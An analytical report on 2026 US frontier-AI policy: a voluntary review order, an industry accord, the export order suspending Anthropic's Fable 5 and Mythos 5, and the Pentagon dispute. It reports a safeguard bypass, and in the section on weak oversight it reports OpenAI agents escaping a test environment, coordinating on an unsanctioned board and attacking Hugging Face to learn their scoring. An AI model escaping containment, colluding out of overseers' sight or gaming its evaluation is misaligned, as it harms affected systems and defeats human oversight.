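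The June order mainly addresses what people could do with a model that is good at hacking, while the accord mainly addresses what a model might do by itself. None of the accord's reported terms gives the government early access, sets a release date or covers the choice of trusted partners. A company could comply fully with the accord and still not know whether it needed the government's approval for its next launch.

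Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. The Federal Trade Commission could possibly do so, since it can act against companies that deceive consumers and might in principle treat a broken public promise as deception. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead Trump's AI task force. But when Trump named the agencies that would deal with people who misuse models, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the commission.

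The accord leaves room for later legislation and includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and on the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, may be more interested than Trump in codifying the steps.

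Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. But Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the country should put "so much faith in self-policing". Rugaber and colleagues also note that companies were already doing some of what they promised or had committed to it before. That makes the accord easy to sign and limits the credit it deserves for audits that would have happened anyway.

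### The task force and its December deadlines

The accord came without dates. Supplying them fell to Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It formally adopted its charter on October 15, as Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the charter started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, which ends in mid-February 2027. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk:

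- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

Clayton was to run a working group on the accord with Cairncross, whose post Clayton has since taken over on an acting basis.

A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that this prompted the task force's first "action". The task force's leaders told AI companies that failings such as "delayed notification" of an incident "will not be tolerated". Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, was to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other trouble.

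The warning sounds like one from a regulator, but a regulator can usually name the rule that a company has broken. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its October meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited. The warning still carries weight because the heads of the intelligence community and the Federal Trade Commission are among those giving it. It left each company to judge what it would have to do to comply, and by when.

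On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. Semafor reported them first, and the White House published the commitments that evening on X. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out. By December 31, 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

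By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These dates are an improvement, since anyone can check on January 1 whether OpenAI has an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also writes the standards it will be audited against, and these are due a month after it must hire its auditor. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's, adds that the "critical areas" the controls must monitor were still not fully defined. Two companies could therefore meet every deadline while their auditors check quite different things.

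Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That seems about right. Missing a deadline would not break a law, but it would embarrass a company in front of the officials who may decide its next export licence or government contract, and that might be enough to make it act.

The table sets out who owes what to whom under the public documents and the reporting on them.

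| Instrument | Who has to act | What follows if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14409, section 3 (June 2) | Federal departments, which had to build the test and the framework | The president can overrule or replace officials, but the order gives outsiders no right to sue |
| Voluntary framework (August) | Developers that choose to take part, on unpublished terms | Unknown |
| "Super Intelligence" order (September 29) | Federal agencies, when choosing their words | A matter between the president and the agencies |
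| Joint Commitment (September 29) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | No enforcement mechanism announced |
| Deadlines (December 3) | The same six companies | The pledges remain voluntary |

Microsoft is missing from the last two rows, although it had agreed to government testing in May. A company can therefore take part in one arrangement without joining the others.

### When a voluntary scheme works as a licence

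None of these documents requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. But a request can have the same effect as a licensing requirement if the company has no real choice but to comply. By comparison, under drug approval, which Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett once suggested as a template for AI, a company can't legally sell a drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The agency also publishes its standards, and a company can challenge a refusal.

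The consequences of refusal and the identity of the decision-maker show whether a voluntary scheme is working as a licence. Public criteria and a right of appeal are also worth checking, because they protect companies from arbitrary decisions. A scheme without them is no less of a licence, but it is worse for the companies subject to it.

The June order sets no penalty for refusing a review, and no public account of the government's request to OpenAI includes an explicit threat. But the request came two weeks after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which Axios wrote at the time was "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could eventually reach other developers. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies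 agree to share AI models with US government*. OpenAI could see what had happened to a rival at odds with the government, and it risked losing government business of its own because it had signed an agreement with the Pentagon covering its AI models.

This evidence is circumstantial, and the two disputes with Anthropic had their own causes. It shows that OpenAI had a motive to comply but does not prove that it complied out of fear. OpenAI had supported the outline of the order, so it might have agreed to a short delay even if refusing had carried no risk.

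On the available evidence, the government made the decisions that mattered, at least for the 12 days between June 26 and July 8. OpenAI carried out the restriction, but the White House asked for it. If CNBC's report is accurate, officials also controlled access, and according to Axios they cleared the broad launch. The White House's denial counts against this, though it would be more persuasive if the White House explained what officials did during those 12 days.

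**Were the criteria public?** No. The threshold was secret or unfinished, and so was the framework.

The order provides no appeal. A request is also harder to challenge than a formal decision, because a court will ask what the government ordered. Anthropic could at least read the letter that imposed its export controls. A company that has agreed to a request has no refusal to challenge in court, and the government would probably argue first that the company consented.

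The GPT-5.6 request looks a lot like a temporary licence, without the protections that a licensing law would normally include. That conclusion is weakest on the consequences of refusal, because nobody outside the talks knows what OpenAI expected to happen if it said no.

### Conner's case and the best reply to it

Conner goes further and applies the label to the whole arrangement. In Lawfare he calls it a new de facto licensing system, and in an article for the Center for American Progress he describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. The label matters to him because his complaint is largely about authority, and calling a licensing system something else avoids the argument over whether Trump may issue licences.

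The unanswered questions about the framework strengthen Conner's case. Without knowing which models it covers, a cautious developer has to treat every strong model as covered. Officials can also apply an unpublished rule differently to two companies without outsiders being able to tell. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider the suspension of Anthropic's model alongside the order, including its effects on whether industry complies, though it did not endorse Conner's conclusion. A company deciding how to answer an official's request will surely connect the suspension and the order too.

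The best reply is that companies agreed to testing before there was any order to obey. In their May testing agreements, Google, Microsoft and xAI promised to share early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreements that gave Commerce's standards agency access to major new models before and after release. These companies had good reasons to want testing, because the government has classified knowledge of how attackers work, and a company that finds a dangerous flaw before launch avoids both the harm and the lawsuits.

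Developers also delay their own models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". If companies do this unprompted, OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 when the government asked is weak evidence of coercion, since the company may have agreed about the risk. A licensing system also normally applies to everyone in the market, whereas a developer can decline the June order's review without violating the order.

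I find this reply convincing about testing but much less so about access. The May agreements let officials examine models but, as far as the reports go, did not let them choose a company's customers or tell it when to launch. A company could hand over an early version for testing and still sell the finished model on schedule. GPT-5.6 involved a limit on who could use a new product, and the fact that testing was voluntary does not show that OpenAI was free to ignore that limit.

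The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, made a similar distinction before Trump signed the order. It argued that voluntary testing at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could give the government what it needed without coercive authority. It was more worried about approval that comes with conditions, because conditions can expand. A government might first ask for proof that a model will not help build a cyber weapon, and a later one might ask a developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X".

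There is no evidence that officials asked OpenAI for anything of that kind. If they had, the public could not have checked the request against published rules, because the White House has so far not offered any. Publishing the framework's procedures would help, as would giving a written reason each time officials ask for a limit on access. If a developer turned down a request, launched on schedule and suffered no reprisal, that would be stronger evidence that the scheme is as voluntary as Trump's order promises.

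## The export order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary review, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued Anthropic a binding order to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless it first obtained a licence. Anthropic had released both three days earlier. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations defending computer systems. By about 10 p.m. that day, nobody could use Fable 5.

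The order lasted 18 days. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Most American export controls work through published rules. A company looks up its product and the destination and applies for a licence if the rules require one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also send an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking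 equipment to particular customers in China. A typical letter might tell a manufacturer not to ship one kind of machine to one Chinese factory.

Lutnick's letter required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic failed to comply.

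The letter also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's home country. For example, an American firm that gives controlled source code to a French engineer in California has exported the code to France. For this purpose, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

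Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, because Anthropic would also have had to identify foreign nationals among its users in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests reach a model through a customer's internal tools or through software agents. Anthropic might know that a bank was its customer without knowing which employee had typed a question. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for all users because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

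The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that even a control on the model's weights alone might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

### The warning from Amazon

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

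The two sides disagree about how much notice Anthropic got, though by both accounts it was less than a day. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no details. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

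A person close to Anthropic also told Axios that the company had notified officials several times about the June 9 release and that they had not objected. Another said in a Reuters report carried by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

In his letter, Lutnick cited as the legal ground an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. He gave no facts to support this, and did not explain how those users would do so or why the risk required a ban on British or Canadian users.

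Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had seen a demonstration of the reported bypass, which turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that recalling every model with a narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

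Anthropic later tested other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws described in Amazon's report. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but outside experts mostly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

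David Sacks gave the administration's version on X the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then acted reluctantly. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

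### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities, and what criteria he would use to lift the order. They requested answers by June 26.

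On that day Lutnick partly lifted the ban. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, so the company no longer had to sort these users by nationality. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the list, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline, presumably because anyone could use it.

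Lutnick withdrew the whole licence requirement on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

Anthropic also made commitments to the government:

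- early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release
- prompt notice of serious ways past its safeguards, and of patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint security research
- work on a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry

Nobody outside the talks knows which of these steps were conditions for lifting the order. Lutnick wrote on June 26 that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate. Anthropic described its list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Only the new classifier directly addressed the reported weakness. But according to Anthropic, researchers at Commerce's own testing centre judged both the old and new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong.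 If so, it is hard to see why the old ones had justified a worldwide ban.

Lutnick announced the result in terms a licensing authority would use. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes him as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. For these to support the order, three premises have to hold:

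1. The models are items that export law covers.
2. Letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting or releasing it.
3. The two provisions can reach every foreign person in every country.

Export law applies most easily to a model's weights, since they are the technology itself. A Biden-era rule would have controlled the weights of advanced models, but Trump's Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025. Mayer Brown believes the June letter would be the first time the department has controlled a model itself rather than its weights or source code. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not name that item.

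Rozenshtein offers the government a way around this by suggesting that some of a model's replies might count as technology, for instance if they helped an adversary operate hacking software already subject to export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers that Lutnick restricted the models, not particular replies. It adds that Anthropic could plausibly invoke an exception for software already in wide circulation.

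The premise that access to a model counts as an export matters most, because users of a closed model never receive its weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology is not a release of it. Its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

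The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A foreign laboratory that sends enough questions to Fable might copy some of its abilities without seeing the weights, and Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet the regulations leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export. If the possibility of recovering source code does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation with a model a release.

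The military intelligence regulation applies to a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person. The provision on emerging technologies isn't limited to those countries, but the 2018 Act requires agency consultation and public notice before the department identifies a technology as emerging. The House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process.

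Rozenshtein called the legal authority "facially plausible", but he wrote that on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and he too doubted that remote use of a model is an export. The two analyses based on the published text are less favourable to the government. On the arguments so far, the order probably exceeded what the law allows, at least for customers who never had the weights.

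A company in Anthropic's position can apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. The department is harder to sue than most agencies because the Export Control Reform Act exempts its decisions from the general statute on judicial review. A challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. To apply for a licence, Anthropic would have had to ask permission to serve the whole foreign public, and the letter gave no criteria for granting it. Anthropic, which had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, negotiated. A long fight with the government could have frightened investors.

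One of Anthropic's customers did sue. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the order. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left little for the court to decide. The Commerce Department could therefore try the same theory on another model.

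### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Many observers suspected that the June order had less to do with Fable than with a quarrel that began in January. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and demanded that Anthropic accept the new language by February 27, and that the company refused on February 26.

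Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems presented a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth made the designation under two laws and also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to the Pentagon. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

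Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of them on August 27, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. One of her main reasons was that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought no one who truly feared sabotage would do (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

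The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's reasoning that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. This fear is narrower than a fear of sabotage, and Anthropic's contract terms made it credible. But the fear better explains why the Pentagon would drop Claude than why it would punish contractors for using Claude elsewhere.

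On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

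### Security measure or political pressure

The Pentagon dispute gave the administration a motive to hurt Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated the June order, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to remove the company. Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael had both publicly attacked Anthropic before the order. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

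But the order started with Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, not with Anthropic's enemies. If people at Anthropic are right that officials had raised no objection to Fable's release on June 9, that also counts against a plan to punish the company, since refusing approval would have been easier and less embarrassing than recalling a public product three days later. The government received new information on June 11 and acted on June 12.

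Sacks denied any connection to the Pentagon dispute and wrote that Anthropic could resolve the matter easily. His denial is weak evidence because he was a participant, but it is consistent with Lutnick lifting the order soon after Anthropic changed its safeguards. However, Anthropic made commitments at the same time, and an administration that wanted to bring a defiant company into line could also have lifted the order once it got them.

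Officials may also have been concerned about China. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this in their talks about the order. If the suspicion was a major reason for the order, it was strange not to tell Anthropic, which could have searched its records for the intruders.

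The treatment of other developers is harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 could also find the flaws in Amazon's report, but OpenAI received no order. An administration official told Axios that rival models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This explanation has some merit, since Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. Officials may have been worried about the abilities behind Fable's safeguards rather than the modest ones Amazon had reached. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that the demonstration was harmless, but it does not show that a more serious bypass would have been harmless too. The White House's caution extended beyond Anthropic, since on June 26 it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, but this was a request rather than an order backed by penalties like the one Anthropic received.

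The breadth of the order is the best evidence that security alone doesn't explain it. Anthropic already blocked users in China. The order cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, the order would still have let an American criminal use Fable. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the same bureau had a permissive policy on selling advanced AI chips to China.

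Much of the order's breadth may come from the law officials used. They wanted to take a model off the market for everyone, and no statute clearly allowed that. Export law let them act the same day, but only by regulating foreigners. The evidence therefore suggests that a real security scare prompted officials to act that week. The quarrel with Anthropic more plausibly explains why they gave the company so little time and trust, though a government in a hurry might have treated another company the same way. The House members asked Lutnick whether his department had evaluated all models against the same standard. Test results from before June 12 showing that the department had done so would be the best evidence that officials did not single Anthropic out.

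## What critics mean by overregulation

Critics use "overregulation" for at least four different complaints about how the administration has treated frontier models, and some of these critics want more regulation overall.

- The government intervenes too much, so its rules cost more in lost progress than they gain in safety.
- The government is unpredictable, so companies cannot tell what officials will ask of them, or when.
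- Officials act without legal limits. No statute clearly gives them the power they are using, and courts and Congress have little chance to check it.
- The rules favour established firms over smaller competitors.

A policy can do well on one of these and badly on another. The review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days, so someone who objects only to the amount of intervention has little reason to oppose it. But the White House has not published the framework, so a developer cannot be sure whether its model is covered. Publishing it would make the review more predictable but no shorter. Industry officials wanted the review cut to 14 days, which would reduce the burden but leave developers just as unsure about coverage.

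### Sacks and the "FDA for AI"

David Sacks makes the best-known case that government could overregulate AI. On June 8, six days after Trump signed the order, he warned on television that the United States could lose the AI race with China if it created "an FDA for AI", an approval system like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said in remarks quoted by Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. "So really, every month counts." He compared fear of AI to a "moral panic" and saw "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe, though he said he was open to evidence. He also accepted that Mythos was a serious security concern, "at the level of a cyber weapon".

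His warning was conditional. The order had just ruled out mandatory licensing under its review section, so Sacks was arguing against a system that some people wanted, not the one Trump had signed. In August he objected to any regulatory agency for AI, which he called a "DMV for AI" after the offices that license American drivers. Such an agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", he wrote, in a post quoted by Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

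If Sacks is right about the size of the lead, a 30-day review equals between a ninth and a sixth of it. But a developer can keep training its next model while officials test the finished one, so the review would not necessarily bring China 30 days closer. The developer would still lose a month of sales, and its customers a month of use. Sacks's argument is stronger against rules that stop a company from building its next model.

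The James Madison Institute fears that conditions for approval will expand, and it draws on China's experience as described in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026). In 2022 Beijing began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. A year later it required public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch. Officials then began withholding approval until a model's answers suited the government, which turned registration into licensing. The example shows how such a system can grow when courts and voters cannot stop it. American courts and voters can check officials, but only if people can find out what those officials are doing.

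### Executives who asked for rules

By late June, some AI companies were more worried about unpredictability than about the number of rules. *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (The Next Web, 2026) cites a June 26 Politico report that executives at frontier AI companies considered Trump's ad hoc oversight more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Two weeks before that report, the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's models offline, and OpenAI was now limiting GPT-5.6 to roughly 20 government-approved partners.

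Some sources for this complaint carry more weight than others. A senior AI executive whom Politico did not name called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, said on the record that the industry wanted a formal process instead of "an ad hoc process and a one-off license". Saif Khan, who made the comparison with Biden, had some stake in it because he had advised Biden's Commerce Department. He called Trump's approach "opaque, almost vibes-based" and blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so hired no experts to prepare for them.

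The comparison is fair in one respect. Biden's last export rule would have controlled chips and model weights going to certain countries, but his administration never tried to block a release inside the United States. Khan's further claim that companies faced "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" was true only briefly, since Fable 5 was available again by July 1 and GPT-5.6 had clearance for a broad launch a week later.

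Fear of retaliation may explain why so few executives gave their names. An adviser to several leading developers told Politico that companies were "walking on eggshells" because lobbying too hard for clear rules might bring export controls on them too. If so, the companies were unhappier than they said publicly. Outsiders also have to rely on anonymous accounts from people with money at stake.

Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) had described the same problem a week earlier as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. Lekas wanted "an actual framework", set by executive order or by Congress. A letter that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published in August also asked for a public framework in statute. Neither request is for deregulation. A law could require more of companies than the June order does and still answer their complaint, as long as companies knew the requirements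 in advance.

### Power without legal limits

The Center for American Progress objects to who holds the power to restrict AI models and how little constrains it. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. Under its proposal, officials would have to disclose any restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. These limits would apply whatever law officials used, so they would cover an export order like the one against Anthropic.

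The group's main reason is the potential for abuse. It imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart, or holding back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. It presents both cases as hypothetical and offers no evidence that either has happened. Even a short delay can be dangerous, because a few weeks of exclusive access just before an election could matter a great deal.

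One opponent, the nonprofit Protect Democracy, sued in early September to enforce a freedom of information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Winning the suit would bring disclosure but would not by itself limit what officials can do.

### A framework that large companies have read

On September 9, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They included conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, along with Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accept that officials may need to withhold parts of the text for security or confidentiality, but they want the standards, requirements and procedures made public. They warn that sharing these only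 with the largest companies "may unduly influence market structure, enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. Regulatory capture occurs when rules are shaped to serve the established firms they govern.

The evidence so far shows unequal access more clearly than capture. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), although a White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. Consulting the three made sense because their models were the most likely to be covered. To show capture, a critic would need to find terms that the three companies obtained and that hurt their competitors, which no outsider can do while the text is secret. It is easier to show that developers who have not read the text are at a disadvantage.

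### The case that oversight is too weak

Many critics think the government has done too little. CSIS took the June order as a sign that the administration had "little appetite to regulate" a booming industry, a position at odds with most of the public. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order created some of the structure for a mandatory system but ruled one out.

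Their case became stronger in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August 2026 and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be to find out how the evaluation was scored.

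OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. According to Kahn, it also tightened its test environments and began monitoring its models' written reasoning more closely.

The break-in exposed a gap in the June order, which ties the timing of the government's access to a model's release, because these agents did their damage during a test inside the company. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to European regulators, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. Sacks had said in June that he was open to evidence, and the break-in was evidence that the danger was more than speculation. It does not show which rule would have prevented the attack, and OpenAI did stop some of its work without being legally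 required to.

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. People who work at AI companies know the technology well, and a slowdown could cost them money. But the signatories asked for the means to control the pace, a more modest request than an immediate halt.

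Dario Amodei has gone further in stages. In June his company proposed mandatory independent testing, with a government power to block or delay dangerous deployments. In September he called for slower progress. On November 30 he set out five elements for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026):

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators working inside the companies
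- a speed limit on using AI to build better AI
- measures to pace the frontier as a whole

According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training as well as releases. He still opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

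Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The company is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

This would restrict developers far more than Trump's order does, yet some safety advocates think it is too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. Sacks also bases his argument on the short lead, but concludes that the country must avoid delays.

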